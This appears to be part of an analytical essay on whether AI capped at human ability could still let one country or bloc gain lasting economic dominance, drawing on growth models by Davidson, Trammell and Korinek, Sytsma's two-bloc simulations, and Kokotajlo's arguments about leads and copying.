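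Acceleration also needs new ideas, which seem to get harder to find. Trammell and Korinek cite an estimate which implies that research effort must grow by about 3 per cent a year to keep technology improving by 1 per cent. Suppose that AI automates research but production still needs people. A 1 per cent improvement in technology then raises output by about 1 per cent, which pays for 1 per cent more research. That research improves technology by only a third of a per cent, so each round of improvement is smaller than the last and the feedback fades.

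If machines also do all of production, a 1 per cent improvement has a much larger effect, because the extra output builds more machines, which produce more output. If natural resources have a weight of 5 per cent in production, which Trammell and Korinek treat as an upper bound today, the 1 per cent improvement eventually raises output by about 20 per cent. That pays for 20 per cent more research, which supports a further improvement of 6 or 7 per cent. Each round is now larger than the last, so growth accelerates.

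This calculation doesn't require AI that thinks better than a person. Trammell and Korinek point out that the same mathematics describes a world in which people do all the work but population rises in proportion to output. The economist Michael Kremer used such a model to explain why population growth sped up over the million years before the industrial era. More food supported more people, who had more ideas. Human-level minds were enough for superexponential growth, although it was extremely slow by modern standards.

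A cap at human ability would remove some of the reasons to expect faster research. Without it, a single large AI system might combine more ideas at once than a human brain can hold, or master more existing knowledge than any person could. The cap would still allow copies of the best human-level researcher. Copying would avoid the decline in researchers' average ability that may have occurred as research expanded. Trammell and Korinek cite another estimate that removes the effect of this decline, in which 3 per cent growth in research effort would support improvements of 1.8 per cent a year instead of 1 per cent.

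Research may yield much larger gains in computing than in the economy as a whole. Trammell and Korinek infer from the history of semiconductors that 1 per cent more research might raise chip efficiency by as much as 5 per cent, if the industry did not depend on advances made elsewhere. For software, they report estimates of more than 1 per cent from the same increase in research. At such rates, automated research could make the number of AI workers grow faster and faster before robots arrived, although physical inputs would still limit what those workers could produce.

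Physical laws would limit any researcher, whether or not its ability is capped at the human level. Aghion and colleagues note that computers have become about a hundred billion times faster since the Second World War, while power stations have become only modestly more efficient.

Trammell and Korinek also raise the possibility that progress depends on what producers learn by making things. This would slow research everywhere, but it would give the larger economy an advantage, because its producers make more and so learn more. That advantage would remain even if AI never exceeded human ability.

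### Davidson's argument that one country could outgrow the world

Davidson's Forethought essay applies increasing returns to rival countries, and he calls the result the Superexponential Growth Argument. He assumes that AI and robots automate both cognitive and physical labour, so that a country can spend its output on creating more labour. In the simplest version, countries neither trade nor share technology, and each country's output follows the same equation:

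Y(t) = Y₀ ÷ (1 − kY₀t)

Y₀ is the country's starting output, t is time, and k sets how strongly size speeds up growth. At every moment the economy grows at the rate k × Y, so an economy 1.5 times as large grows 1.5 times as fast. As t approaches 1 ÷ (kY₀), the denominator approaches zero, so output in the formula approaches infinity. This happens sooner for the larger economy. The table shows how two economies grow from starting outputs of 60 and 40.

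| Share of the time to the leader's blow-up | Leader's output | Follower's output | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60 | 40 | 1.5:1 |
| 50% | 120 | 60 | 2:1 |
| 90% | 600 | 100 | 6:1 |
| 99% | 6,000 | 118 | 51:1 |

The ratio widens slowly at first and very fast at the end. If the leader starts out growing at 3 per cent a year, its blow-up comes after about 33 years. The ratio reaches 6:1 in year 30, when the leader is growing at a rate of 30 per cent a year. Three years later it reaches 51:1, when the leader's rate is 300 per cent a year and its output doubles about every 12 weeks.

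The equation predicts infinite output in finite time. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) notes that this is physically impossible, although growth could still accelerate strongly. Limits on energy and materials, and the time it takes to build factories, would slow the leader well before that point. The 51:1 ratio is therefore much less credible than the 6:1 ratio, and even 6:1 requires far faster growth than any large economy has achieved.

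Davidson's argument, however, only needs output to double every couple of years, not to become infinite. At 3 per cent growth, an economy 50 per cent larger than its rival is about 14 years ahead. If both follow the same path and output eventually doubles every two years, that 14-year lead amounts to seven doublings, so the leader produces 128 times as much as its rival. At 18 per cent growth, it would produce only about ten times as much. Davidson guesses that output could double in weeks at the limit of technology.

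A ceiling on growth would also make the lead temporary. Suppose both economies in the table cannot grow past 600. The leader reaches that level in year 30 and the follower in about year 47, when the lead disappears. The leader would have those 17 years to do something lasting with its advantage.

### Trade, self-sufficiency and the risk of a later split

The objection Davidson finds most persuasive is that followers can copy the leader's technology. Another is that countries trade, so each one's growth depends on what the others produce, and a bloc of trading partners grows as a single economy. The United States has about 25 per cent of world output. If every other country joined a single bloc, the equation implies that the American share would fall below 5 per cent by the time the bloc was 90 per cent of the way to its blow-up. A country can therefore gain from cutting off the others only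 if it, or its own bloc, already has more than half of world output.

Davidson thinks the United States could plausibly pass that mark through its lead in AI, by analogy with Britain, whose share of world output rose eightfold. The ratio of American output to the rest of the world's is now 1:3, and a similar rise would make it 8:3, or a little over 70 per cent of the total.

The analogy with Britain is weak. In the figures Davidson uses, Britain's share rose from 1 per cent in 1500 to 8 per cent in 1900, and the rise began long before the first factories. To grow eightfold relative to the rest over 400 years, a leader needs to outpace them by only about half a per cent a year, compared with about 11 per cent a year over 20 years. Britain also started from a tiny share and was still far below half at its peak. The calculation shows how large a change would be needed, but gives little reason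 to expect it.

An alliance would be closer to the threshold. Davidson's figures for the United States, the European Union, Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia add up to 50.5 per cent of world output. But an alliance with such a thin majority would gain very little until late in the process. If the two blocs started at 50.5 and 49.5 per cent, the ratio of their outputs would be only 1.2:1 when the larger bloc was 90 per cent of the way to its blow-up, and 3:1 at 99 per cent. The alliance would also lose its majority if almost any member left.

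Another objection is that no country can produce everything it needs. Advanced chips, for example, depend on lithography machines from the Dutch company ASML, which would be very hard to replace. Davidson replies that a leader with more than half of world output might accept a temporary loss. If cutting off trade reduced every country's output to a third of its previous level, the leader would keep its majority and could still outgrow the rest. It could also use the threat of cutting off trade to negotiate a better deal, or withdraw from trade gradually.

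This reply depends on the losses being equal and the recovery quick. If the break cut the leader's output to a third but the rest of the world's only by half, economies of 60 and 40 would both fall to 20, and the leader would have given up its advantage. After falling to a third of its size, an economy growing at 18 per cent a year would need between six and seven years to recover, while one that doubled every year would need about 19 months. Voters and governments would find the shorter recovery much easier to accept.

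The last objection is that outgrowing the rest sets a precedent. Davidson imagines 100 people with equal shares of the economy. If 51 of them form a bloc and outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 could later do the same to the remaining 25. People who foresaw this might refuse to join the first bloc. Davidson answers that some would take the risk anyway, that AI might help members make binding commitments, that a shared ideology could hold the bloc together, and that a national government could stop part of its own country from breaking away. He finds the last two answers the most convincing. They fit a single large country better than an alliance with a majority of half a per cent, whose members each have their own government.

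### Making a temporary lead permanent

Davidson's second argument is that a country could seize resources that nobody yet owns. He mentions the high seas and patents, but he mainly means space. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so whoever controlled the solar system's energy could have an economy far larger than any on Earth.

Seizing resources might not increase the leader's share. A country with 60 per cent of world output might be able to claim only 60 per cent of the solar system, particularly if other countries saw the danger and claimed what they could. Davidson leaves open whether the first to arrive could take nearly everything.

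But even a proportional division could make a temporary lead last. Suppose the leader's output in the 60 and 40 example has reached 600 while the follower's is at 100. If growth on Earth then stops, the follower catches up. But if the two divide the solar system in proportion to their output before that happens, the leader gets about 86 per cent of it. The follower can later match the leader's technology, but it will have far less energy and material.

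It isn't clear that the leader would go to space in time. Trammell and Korinek note that people use less than one five-thousandth as much energy as reaches the Earth's surface in sunlight. If energy use grew by 18 per cent a year, it would take about 50 years to match that sunlight. For most of that period, building on Earth would probably be cheaper than building in space, so a leader that wanted to secure its position might have to go to space well before it needed the energy. Its claim there would be permanent only if the leader could still defend it once rivals had equally good spacecraft.

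### Which steps need AI above human level

Most steps in the two arguments depend on many workers, including machines that do physical work, but do not strictly require a mind better than a person's.

| Step | What it needs |
|---|---|
| More output from more AI workers | Human-level AI, until physical work runs short |
| Fast growth at a constant rate | Human-level AI and robots that can build more robots, chips and factories |
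| Faster growth for the larger economy | The same, plus discoveries that the follower cannot use |
| A rise from a quarter to over half of world output | Under a cap, a very large lead in AI workers and robots; a quality gap would make it easier |
| Output that doubles in weeks | Technology near its physical limits, which human-level AI would probably reach more slowly, if at all |
| A lasting claim on most of the solar system | Self-replicating machines in space, and a lead that lasts until they are working |

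The cap on AI ability probably most weakens the case for a leading country rising above half of world output. Davidson supposes that a lead in AI could take the United States there, but that lead can include better AI as well as more of it. If every country's AI is equally able, the leader's only AI advantage is having more of it, which it must use to build robots and factories while other countries do the same. This would be especially hard for a state with a large compute lead and a small industrial base.

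Slower growth also gives rivals more time to respond. A lead of a few months could be overwhelming if output doubled in weeks, but would mean only a few per cent more output if it doubled every four years.

### How much acceleration economists expect

Davidson acknowledges that most economists do not expect even AI that could do all human work to speed up growth significantly. But *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), a review of the arguments, finds that economists' standard growth models generally predict explosive growth if AI can effectively replace people in most or all tasks. It also reports that Davidson had earlier put the chance of explosive growth this century at 30 per cent if sufficiently advanced AI arrives. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether AI will replace people so completely, and whether regulation or some other obstacle will prevent it.

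Charles Jones (2026), one of Aghion's co-authors, takes a position between the two in *AI and Our Economic Future*. He thinks it "distinctly possible" that automating intelligence will make growth accelerate, but expects "weak links", the essential tasks that improve slowly, to hold it back. A desktop computer now has 100 million times as many transistors as people could use in the 1970s, but people's productivity has not risen in proportion.

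In a September 2025 revision, Trammell and Korinek found that growth was not yet accelerating and that machines and human labour still complemented each other. They add that if automated research started an acceleration, there might be little warning in economic statistics. The lack of acceleration so far is therefore better evidence about the present than about a future in which AI and robots do all the work.

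Forecasts for the next few years vary with how much work AI takes over. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the AI company Anthropic's research institute, sets out modest, substantial and extreme scenarios for the years to 2030. In the modest scenario, AI adds less than half a percentage point to growth. If the leader's growth rose from 2 to 2.5 per cent a year while its rival's stayed at 2 per cent, a lead of 1.5:1 would widen only to about 1.65:1 after 20 years.

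## A two-bloc model of lasting economic dominance

Simple growth equations show what happens to a lead if the follower copies nothing, or if both sides grow at the same rate forever. In practice, followers copy, leaders learn from using their own technology, and both choose how much to reinvest. In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma (2026) combines these forces in one model and asks when a lead grows and when it fades.

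Sytsma defines a decisive economic advantage as a lead that feedback keeps widening until the follower cannot restore the balance. This depends more on whether the gap is growing than on how large it is. A state only 10 per cent richer than its rival may have such an advantage if the ratio will keep growing, but a state ten times as rich does not have one if the ratio is shrinking. He adds that this advantage would not by itself let the leader coerce anyone, and that later changes could still reverse it.

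Sytsma's model contains only two blocs, and only the ratios between them matter, so unlike Davidson's argument for Forethought, it does not require the leader to hold more than half of world output.

### Three gaps and how they change

The two blocs, a leader and a follower, can be countries or alliances. Each produces a single good using capital, human workers and AI workers, and AI can replace people in every task. The model tracks three gaps between the blocs. The technology gap, x, is the difference in how much each worker, human or AI, produces. The deployment gap, z, is the difference in how much AI labour each bloc uses per person. The hardware gap, h, is the difference in the computing capacity available to run AI.

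Each gap is the logarithm of a ratio, so 0 means parity, 0.69 means 2:1, 1.61 means 5:1 and 4.61 means 100:1. After the leader's initial head start has faded, the gaps change each year as follows:

change in x = λx·x + β·min(z, h)

change in z = ρ·x + λz·z − τ·max(z − h, 0)

change in h = μ·y + λh·h

During the head start, each equation also has a constant that favours the leader.

The three λ terms describe how the size of each gap affects its own growth. If λx is negative, the technology gap shrinks as the follower copies the leader and does its own research. At −0.14, the logarithm of the gap halves about every five years, so a 4:1 lead becomes 2:1 in that time. If λx is positive, the gap widens on its own because better technology helps the leader improve its technology faster. Sytsma uses a positive λx to represent an intelligence explosion.

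The other terms link the gaps to each other. β is the strength of learning, or how much faster the leader's technology improves because it runs more AI. Only AI that is running contributes to learning, so the equation uses the smaller of z and h. ρ is how much better technology increases deployment, and τ is how much a shortage of chips limits it. μ is how much a lead in income, y, adds to the lead in hardware.

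The income gap depends partly on capital (ordinary machines and buildings), which has a weight of 0.3 in production. If capital adjusts quickly, investment soon matches any gain in productivity, and the income gap is x + z. If it adjusts slowly, a leader that suddenly becomes twice as productive at first earns only about 1.6 times as much as the follower (2⁰·⁷). This ratio rises toward 2 as the leader builds more machines.

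### When a lead feeds itself

Capital can adjust quickly or slowly, and hardware can be plentiful or scarce, which gives four regimes. A positive λx makes the lead grow in all four, at least for the values Sytsma considers. If λx is negative, the outcome depends on whether the links between the gaps are strong enough to overcome the follower's tendency to catch up.

| | Hardware is plentiful | Hardware limits deployment |
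|---|---|---|
| Capital adjusts quickly | The lead grows if βρ > λxλz | The lead grows if βμ > λx(λh + μ) |
| Capital adjusts slowly | Same condition, but income responds later | Same condition is enough, but income responds later |

The condition in the middle column describes a deployment flywheel, in which using AI produces data and experience that improve technology, and better technology leads to more use. The product βρ measures the strength of this loop, and λxλz, the product of two negative numbers, measures the strength of the forces that close the gaps. If λx and λz are both −0.2, their product is 0.04, so the lead grows if β and ρ are both above 0.2.

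When hardware is scarce, a richer leader uses its wealth to buy more chips, runs more AI on them, improves its technology and becomes richer still. If λx and λh are both −0.2 and μ is 0.1, the right-hand side of the condition is 0.02, so the lead grows if β is above 0.2. A chip shortage slows the leader's deployment, but it doesn't necessarily help the follower, because the richer side can buy more of the available chips.

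Slow capital accumulation delays the effect of a technology lead on income, but it cannot turn a growing lead into a shrinking one. A follower might therefore see only a small income gap for some years after the technology gap starts to widen.

### What the simulations found

Nobody has measured most of these effects, so Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with values drawn uniformly at random from set ranges. λx ran from −0.30 to 0.50, β and ρ from 0 to 1, and μ from 0.003 to 0.1. λz and λh were always negative. The leader's head start lasted 3, 6, 12 or 24 months, and each run covered 20 years.

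In about 21 per cent of runs, the lead was shrinking towards parity. In another 28 per cent, it was growing but had not reached a hundredfold income gap by year 20. Leads in this second group averaged 1.3:1, so a run can meet the formal definition of a decisive economic advantage when the leader is only 30 per cent richer. The remaining 2,024 runs, about half, reached the hundredfold gap. Two blocs that began level would need annual growth rates about 26 percentage points apart to reach that gap in 20 years.

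Of those 2,024 runs, 1,942 involved self-reinforcing technology, 80 depended on the hardware loop and 2 depended on the deployment flywheel alone. Runs of the last kind were rare partly because a leader that keeps deploying more AI soon runs short of chips, and the hardware loop then takes over.

A longer head start made extreme outcomes more common but barely changed how often the lead eventually faded. With fast capital, the share of runs reaching a hundredfold gap rose from 46 per cent after a three-month head start to 62 per cent after two years, while the share that converged stayed between 20 and 22 per cent. The head start therefore mainly affected how large a lead became, and whether it lasted depended on the feedback.

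The hundredfold gap also took longer to appear without self-reinforcing technology. Sytsma's plain-language post, also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, gives a median of about 14.5 years when the lead came from accumulation alone, compared with about 10 years when technology reinforced itself. Some of the runs with self-reinforcing technology took as few as three years.

These shares depend on the range chosen for λx, so they are not probabilities. Positive values make up five-eighths of that range, so about 62 per cent of runs were bound to diverge. A narrower range, from −0.30 to 0.30, would have reduced that share to half. Sytsma found little change with other cut-offs for an extreme gap, but those tests do not address how much weight the range gives to self-reinforcing technology.

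The upper limit of that range comes from work on AI systems that improve AI software. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that, once AI can do all AI research, software might improve fast enough to overcome the growing difficulty of finding new ideas, even with a fixed stock of chips. Sytsma started with software efficiency doubling every six months, which is a growth rate of about 1.4 a year in natural logarithms. He assumed that automation makes this progress four times as fast, that half of software progress matters for the wider economy, and that a quarter of the extra speed remains as a gap between the blocs. This gives about 0.53, which he rounded down to 0.5.

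This calculation seems to treat a yearly increase as a growth rate. The 0.53 is the amount by which the technology gap, x, grows in a year, but the model multiplies λx by x itself. At λx = 0.5, x grows by 0.5 a year when it is 1 (a gap of 2.7:1) and by 1.0 a year when it is 2 (a gap of 7.4:1). A steady research advantage would therefore become an accelerating one, which may explain the size of some of the most extreme runs.

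### Can the follower stop it?

Sytsma then reran the simulations that had reached a hundredfold gap, starting from the moment when the leader first became five times as rich, and let the follower respond. In "full-stack denial", the follower restricts the leader's access to advanced chips, supply chains and infrastructure, which slows both its technology and its investment in hardware. In "ecosystem containment", the follower persuades other countries not to adopt the leader's AI, through measures such as technical standards and purchasing rules. The table gives the percentage of runs in which each response kept the gap below a hundredfold until year 20.

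| Follower's response | Self-reinforcing technology | No self-reinforcing technology |
|---|---|---|
| Weak denial | 3.0% | 30.1% |
| Medium denial | 6.2% | 67.5% |
| Strong denial | 11.5% | 92.8% |
| Weak containment | 0.3% | 9.6% |
| Medium containment | 0.6% | 14.5% |
| Strong containment | 0.8% | 19.3% |

When technology reinforces itself, the follower's denial measures reduce deployment and investment but don't remove the main source of the lead. In the other runs, denial weakens several links in the loop at once and can restore convergence. Even when medium denial failed to prevent the hundredfold gap in those runs, it delayed it by nearly five years on average, compared with less than one year when technology reinforced itself.

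Sytsma concludes that acting early matters more than acting forcefully. This fits the runs with self-reinforcing technology, where strong denial worked about a quarter of the time if the follower began early but only 11.5 per cent of the time at a 5:1 income gap. It fits the other runs less well. In those, the follower's chance of success at 5:1 rose from 30 per cent with weak denial to 93 per cent with strong denial, and strong denial worked nearly as well at somewhat later starting points as at early ones. These runs are the most like a world with a human-level cap, but there were only about 80 of them.

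The simulation also assumes that the follower can impose these measures. A state could deny its richer rival chips or infrastructure only if it or its allies controlled something the rival needed and could not quickly make itself.

### What a human-level cap removes

Sytsma did not run the model with a cap on AI ability, so the calculations from here on use his equations and ranges but are not his. The simplest way to model a cap is to drop every run in which technology reinforces itself (those with a positive λx). About 1,500 runs should remain, including all the runs that converged, because every run with a positive λx diverges.

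| Outcome after 20 years | All 4,000 runs | About 1,500 runs without self-reinforcing technology |
|---|---|---|
| Lead fading | 21% | 56% |
| Lead growing, but below a hundredfold | 28% | 38% |
| Hundredfold lead | 51% | 5% |

By this calculation, extreme dominance becomes about a tenth as common. The lead still grows in more than 40% of the runs, though usually slowly.

Suppose instead that the cap has a stronger effect and neither bloc can gain any lead in technology, so x stays at zero. If hardware limits deployment and capital adjusts quickly, the income gap then equals the hardware gap, and the third equation becomes:

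change in h = (μ + λh)·h

μ is at most 0.1 and λh at most −0.10, so their sum is never above zero. A compute lead can hold steady in the most favourable case, but in every other case it shrinks. With μ at 0.1 and λh at −0.2, a 5:1 lead falls to about 2.2:1 in seven years. Slow capital doesn't change the condition. Sytsma's text gives the upper limit of λh as −0.09 where his table gives −0.10, but even at −0.09 a 5:1 lead would grow only to about 7:1 in 20 years.

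This result depends heavily on how fast hardware leads fade. If λh were −0.05, with μ still at 0.1, the same 5:1 lead would grow to nearly 80:1 in 20 years. Sytsma based the range for λh on construction times, which are about 2.5 to 6.5 years for chip factories and 1.25 to 5.5 years for data centres. But construction times measure only how soon a follower can add capacity, and the leader can be building during the same years.

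Under the constant returns described earlier, by contrast, two blocs that invest equal shares of their output keep the same ratio. In Sytsma's similar equation for ordinary capital, the capital gap moves towards the income gap and stops when the two are equal. If hardware followed the same rule and there were no technology gap, a 5:1 lead would stay at 5:1. In his model, that happens only when μ + λh is zero, at the edge of the sampled ranges. The model's prediction that a capped compute lead fades therefore comes largely from its assumption that followers catch up in hardware.

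A cap might also leave part of the software feedback in place. AI workers forbidden to build a cleverer AI could still find ways to run more AI workers on the same chips, and the extra workers could look for further efficiency gains. In Sytsma's model, this would appear as a self-reinforcing deployment gap, or a positive λz, but he sampled only negative values. So neither the 5 per cent figure nor the equation for h accounts for a lead that grows as AI workers need less compute. Human-level work must require some minimum amount of compute, so this feedback would end, but nobody knows how far off that minimum is.

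### A technology gap without cleverer AI

Holding x at zero probably assumes too much. Sytsma uses x for technology across the whole economy, including anything that makes people or AI workers more productive. A separate quantity, η, measures how able an AI worker is compared with a person, and he varied it from 1 to 16. A human-level cap limits η, but five times as many human-level researchers could still find better batteries, machine tools or ways to organise a factory.

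Even if AI never exceeds human ability, η could still be about 4. The value 16 represents an AI worker that is four times as efficient as a person and works about four times as many hours, since it can run all week without rest. A cap on ability rules out the greater efficiency but not the longer hours.

The crucial quantity under a cap is therefore β, which measures how much running more AI improves the leader's technology. In the table, the leader starts with 5:1 leads in compute and output but equal technology. The calculations use λx = λh = −0.2 and μ = 0.1, on the assumption that capital adjusts quickly and hardware always limits deployment.

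| β | Compute lead after 7 years | Output lead after 7 years | Compute lead after 20 years | Output lead after 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.2:1 | 2.2:1 | 1.2:1 | 1.2:1 |
| 0.1 | 2.6:1 | 4:1 | 1.7:1 | 2.4:1 |
| 0.3 | 3.8:1 | 17:1 | 6.6:1 | 76:1 |

At 0.1, βμ is 0.01, which is below the threshold of 0.02, so the lead fades. It fades slowly because the leader gains some technology before it loses its advantage in chips. At 0.3, βμ is 0.03, and the lead grows. Even then, the compute lead shrinks for the first few years, so a follower watching only chips might think it was catching up.

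A β of 0.3 requires very fast progress. Suppose that five times as many AI researchers improve technology five times as fast, which is generous, since researchers duplicate each other's work. If the follower's technology improves by 1 per cent a year, the leader's improves by 5 per cent, a difference of 4 percentage points. At a β of 0.3, the initial difference is 48 percentage points, so the follower's technology must already be improving by about 12 per cent a year. Even the threshold of 0.2 requires the follower's technology to improve by about 8 per cent a year. If the follower copies more slowly, so that λx is −0.1, the threshold falls to 0.1, which still requires about 4 per cent a year.

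At today's pace of technological progress, the hardware loop would therefore probably be too weak to sustain a lead. The case for the loop depends on AI having already sped up research for everyone, including the follower. *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025) projects that economies where AI agents make up at least 90 per cent of the research workforce could by 2045 grow at least 25 percentage points faster than economies that use AI only as a tool. If that is right, the threshold is within reach. But the projection comes from an earlier model by the same economist, so it adds little independent support.

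Copying may also become easier. *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026) argues that the cost of reproducing an AI capability tends to fall once someone has demonstrated it, as hardware and algorithms improve and knowledge spreads. If this is true of technology in general, λx would become more negative and the leader would need a larger β.

To show that near-human AI is enough for a decisive advantage, Sytsma gives an example in which η is 1, both β and ρ are 0.9, and all three gaps would otherwise shrink at 0.2 a year. The algebra is right, but the learning effect is enormous. If the leader starts with a 5:1 compute lead and equal technology, its technology would be about 3.5 times as productive as the follower's after one year and more than 100 times after five. But a compute lead can also shrink when AI is equally near human level. In his opposite example, the "scaling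 wall", β is 0.05 and μ is 0.01, and the same 5:1 lead falls to about 1.4:1 in seven years.

### How far the assumptions carry

The initial value of a compute lead depends heavily on the assumption that AI can replace people in every task. In the model, a 5:1 lead in chips gives a 5:1 lead in labour when hardware limits deployment. In the earlier headcounts, this was roughly true only once AI workers far outnumbered people, so the calculations above start from that point.

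In an appendix, Sytsma relaxes this assumption. If A is the amount of AI labour per person, total effective labour per person becomes:

(1 + A^ε)^(1/ε), where ε = (σ − 1) ÷ σ

σ is the elasticity of substitution between AI and human labour. A 1 per cent increase in AI labour then raises effective labour by A^ε ÷ (1 + A^ε) per cent. With σ at 2, this is 0.5 per cent when there is one AI worker per person and about 0.9 per cent when there are a hundred. Sytsma concludes that imperfect substitution weakens the feedback while people still matter, and that the weakening disappears as AI comes to dominate the workforce.

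That conclusion holds only if σ is above 1. If σ is 0.25, the value that Demirer and colleagues estimated for software production, ε is −3. With one AI worker per person, 1 per cent more AI adds 0.5 per cent to effective labour, but with five per person it adds less than 0.01 per cent. A larger compute lead would then add almost nothing, and neither loop could keep the lead growing for long. The appendix does not support the argument if people remain essential for physical work.

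The income gap is also measured per person. With the labour forces used earlier, 170 million in the United States and 770 million in China, a hundredfold lead per person would give the United States about 22 times China's total output, which is still an overwhelming lead. A twofold lead per person would leave the United States with less than half of China's output. Total output is likely to matter more for an arms build-up or a long war.

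Holding the parameters constant probably exaggerates the extreme results. Copying the leader may become more rewarding as the gap widens, because there is more to copy. Sytsma notes that if catch-up grew stronger with the gap, a lead that grows without end in the model would instead settle at a large but finite ratio. Constant parameters could also leave out changes that favour the leader, such as AI workers producing more useful experience as they spread into more industries.

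A two-bloc model leaves out third countries that could sell chips to the follower, join it or overtake both blocs. It also keeps the same bloc ahead until the gap closes. *Modeling AI-Driven Production and Competitiveness* (2025), a simulation of the United States and China, reaches a different result. The United States keeps a stable lead while AI only assists people, but once AI produces on its own, the number of AI agents and their ability drive growth, and China may narrow the gap or move ahead. This depends largely on China's AI agents multiplying and improving at an accelerating rate. A human-level cap would limit how much the agents could improve, so the countries would compete on the number of agents, which would favour whichever country expanded its usable compute faster.

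The two blocs in Sytsma's model never fight. The follower can slow the leader's economy, but it cannot attack data centres, threaten war or strengthen its nuclear forces. In the runs without self-reinforcing technology, the median time to reach a hundredfold gap was more than 14 years, which would give a nuclear-armed follower a long time to consider those options.

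## What shrinks a lead: copying, and rivals building their own compute

A follower can catch up by copying the leader's ideas or by acquiring its own chips. Sytsma's model represents both only as assumed rates of catching up, and what happens to a compute lead if AI never exceeds human ability depends heavily on those rates.

### How long a lead would have to be

Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, argued that a lead of 0.3 to 3 years could be enough for one AI project to dominate, even if progress was gradual and many projects took part. He thought that on several occasions in the past 300 years, the strongest state could have conquered the whole world as it had been 30 years earlier. Iron-hulled steamships, for example, made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860. He assumed that progress would be 10 to 100 times as fast as in the Industrial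 Revolution, so 30 years of progress would take 0.3 to 3 years, and a lead of that length might be worth as much as a 30-year lead was then.

The argument doesn't require AI that is smarter than people, but it does require very fast progress. If a human-level cap held progress to three times the pace of the Industrial Revolution, the leader would need to be ten years ahead. Kokotajlo, who notes that he is not a historian, mostly compares which side would win battles. The United States won battles in Vietnam and Afghanistan without gaining control of either country.

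To explain how one project could get so far ahead, Kokotajlo imagined several projects that each discover ideas, publish some and keep others secret. Everyone can use the published ideas, so the project with the most secrets leads, even if the others together discover far more. The leading project also discovers new ideas slightly faster, so its stock of secrets grows.

He later realised that in this argument he had confused a lead counted in ideas with a lead counted in time. Suppose two identical cars accelerate up a motorway ramp, one three seconds behind the other. The distance between them grows as they speed up, but the second car still reaches every point three seconds after the first. If every project kept all its ideas secret, the leader's stock of extra ideas would grow in the same way while its lead in time stayed the same. But a project probably gets most of its ideas from public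 research. If the share is 90 per cent, public research acts like a strong wind pushing both cars, and the gap in time shrinks as the wind strengthens.

For example, suppose the leader gains 100 ideas a year, 90 from public research and 10 from its own secret research, while the follower gains only the 90. If the leader starts with 270 ideas that the follower lacks, it is three years ahead. Now suppose that all research becomes ten times as fast. The follower gains 900 ideas a year, so a lead of 270 ideas is less than four months. The leader gains 100 secret ideas a year, so after two years it has 470 ideas that the follower lacks, but it is only about six months ahead. By Kokotajlo's standard, it needs a lead of 30 years of progress at the old pace, or 2,700 ideas, which it would reach about 24 years after the speedup.

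If 30 per cent of the leader's ideas were its own secrets, it would reach 2,700 in about eight years. The outcome therefore depends on how much of the world's research the leader does and how much of that research it can keep secret. Kokotajlo concluded that a decisive advantage is less likely when progress is more widely distributed, but still possible.

A state with most of the world's compute might do far more than 10 per cent of the research. *Why America Wins*, by the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group Kokotajlo now leads, estimates that a thousand times as many researchers, each as good as the best people in the field, would make AI progress only 25 times as fast, because they would lack the chips to test their ideas. If the same relationship held for smaller increases, a leader with five times as many researchers as the follower would progress about 2.1 times as fast and make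 about two-thirds of the two states' discoveries. Its share would be larger if it also had extra chips for experiments. The follower would then gain much less from public research and have to rely more on copying the leader's secrets.

### Copying when both sides have AI workers

Davidson's essay for Forethought gives several reasons to expect copying to be easy. Japan and China grew quickly in the twentieth century partly by adopting technology that others had developed. He thinks OpenAI's announcement of o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, made such models much easier to reproduce because it showed how performance improved with extra computation. When a company sells access to its AI, customers can also train their own models on its answers. It also seems unrealistic to him to stop another country from getting even one chip or robot to take apart.

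The leader would also have strong reasons to sell its AI workers' labor abroad. They would be most productive when combined with factories, raw materials and manual workers, most of which are in other countries. Davidson imagines American AI systems directing German workers as they build the first advanced robots in German factories. The next generation of robots would then start out in Germany too. To prevent this, the American government would have to stop its own companies from making very profitable sales.

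Kokotajlo argued that AI would speed up research far more than leaks, because companies and governments would still consist of people. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project but still took four years longer than the United States to produce an atomic bomb. In a later exchange with Davidson, Kokotajlo added that engineers who take apart a foreign product might need months to reproduce it, by which time the leader would have something better. Davidson replied that AI should speed up copying as well as invention, since whoever copies a product starts with more clues than its inventor had.

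They were imagining different followers. Kokotajlo had in mind human engineers trying to copy the work of superhuman AI. He agreed that copying could speed up almost as much as invention if the follower had equally able AI, but he thought that case irrelevant because he expected the leader's AI to be far ahead. Under a shared human-level cap, however, that case becomes the normal one once the follower's AI reaches human level, which makes his reply much weaker.

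The leader would still have more AI workers. With a 5:1 lead, it might assign 1.5 million of them to research while the follower assigns 300,000. If the work can be split among workers with no loss of efficiency, the follower can copy discoveries as fast as the leader makes them only if copying takes at most a fifth of the original effort. That seems plausible for software and for designs that the follower can inspect, but less so for manufacturing methods that can't be worked out from the finished product. The follower would also have to build its own factory, even if it had a perfect copy of the leader's plans.

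AI workers might also leak less than people do. AI Futures Project notes that companies hire away competitors' top researchers with higher salaries and then question them about technical secrets. AI workers do not change employers. But the trained model behind them is a file, and a spy who stole it would get all its skills at once. If AI never exceeds human ability, the follower might need only one such theft, because the leader could never produce a cleverer model.

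### When the follower reaches the ceiling

If AI never exceeds human ability, the leader's AI stops improving once it reaches human level, and a follower's AI matches it on reaching the same level. Without that cap, the leader's AI could keep improving while the follower tried to catch up. If the leader reached human level in January and the follower was seven months behind, the cap would mean that the gap in quality closed in August.

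Judging by recent models, the delay could be short. According to Epoch AI, the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026. This estimate uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of ability. The average gap was about as large as the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives longer lags for some skills, including six to seven months in cyber capabilities and about seven months on a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly.

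A rival state may have closed models of its own, so its best model matters more than the best open one. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. These figures measure test results, and a model that matches another on tests may still be worse at a long, messy job. The follower could therefore take longer than these gaps to get true human-level AI workers.

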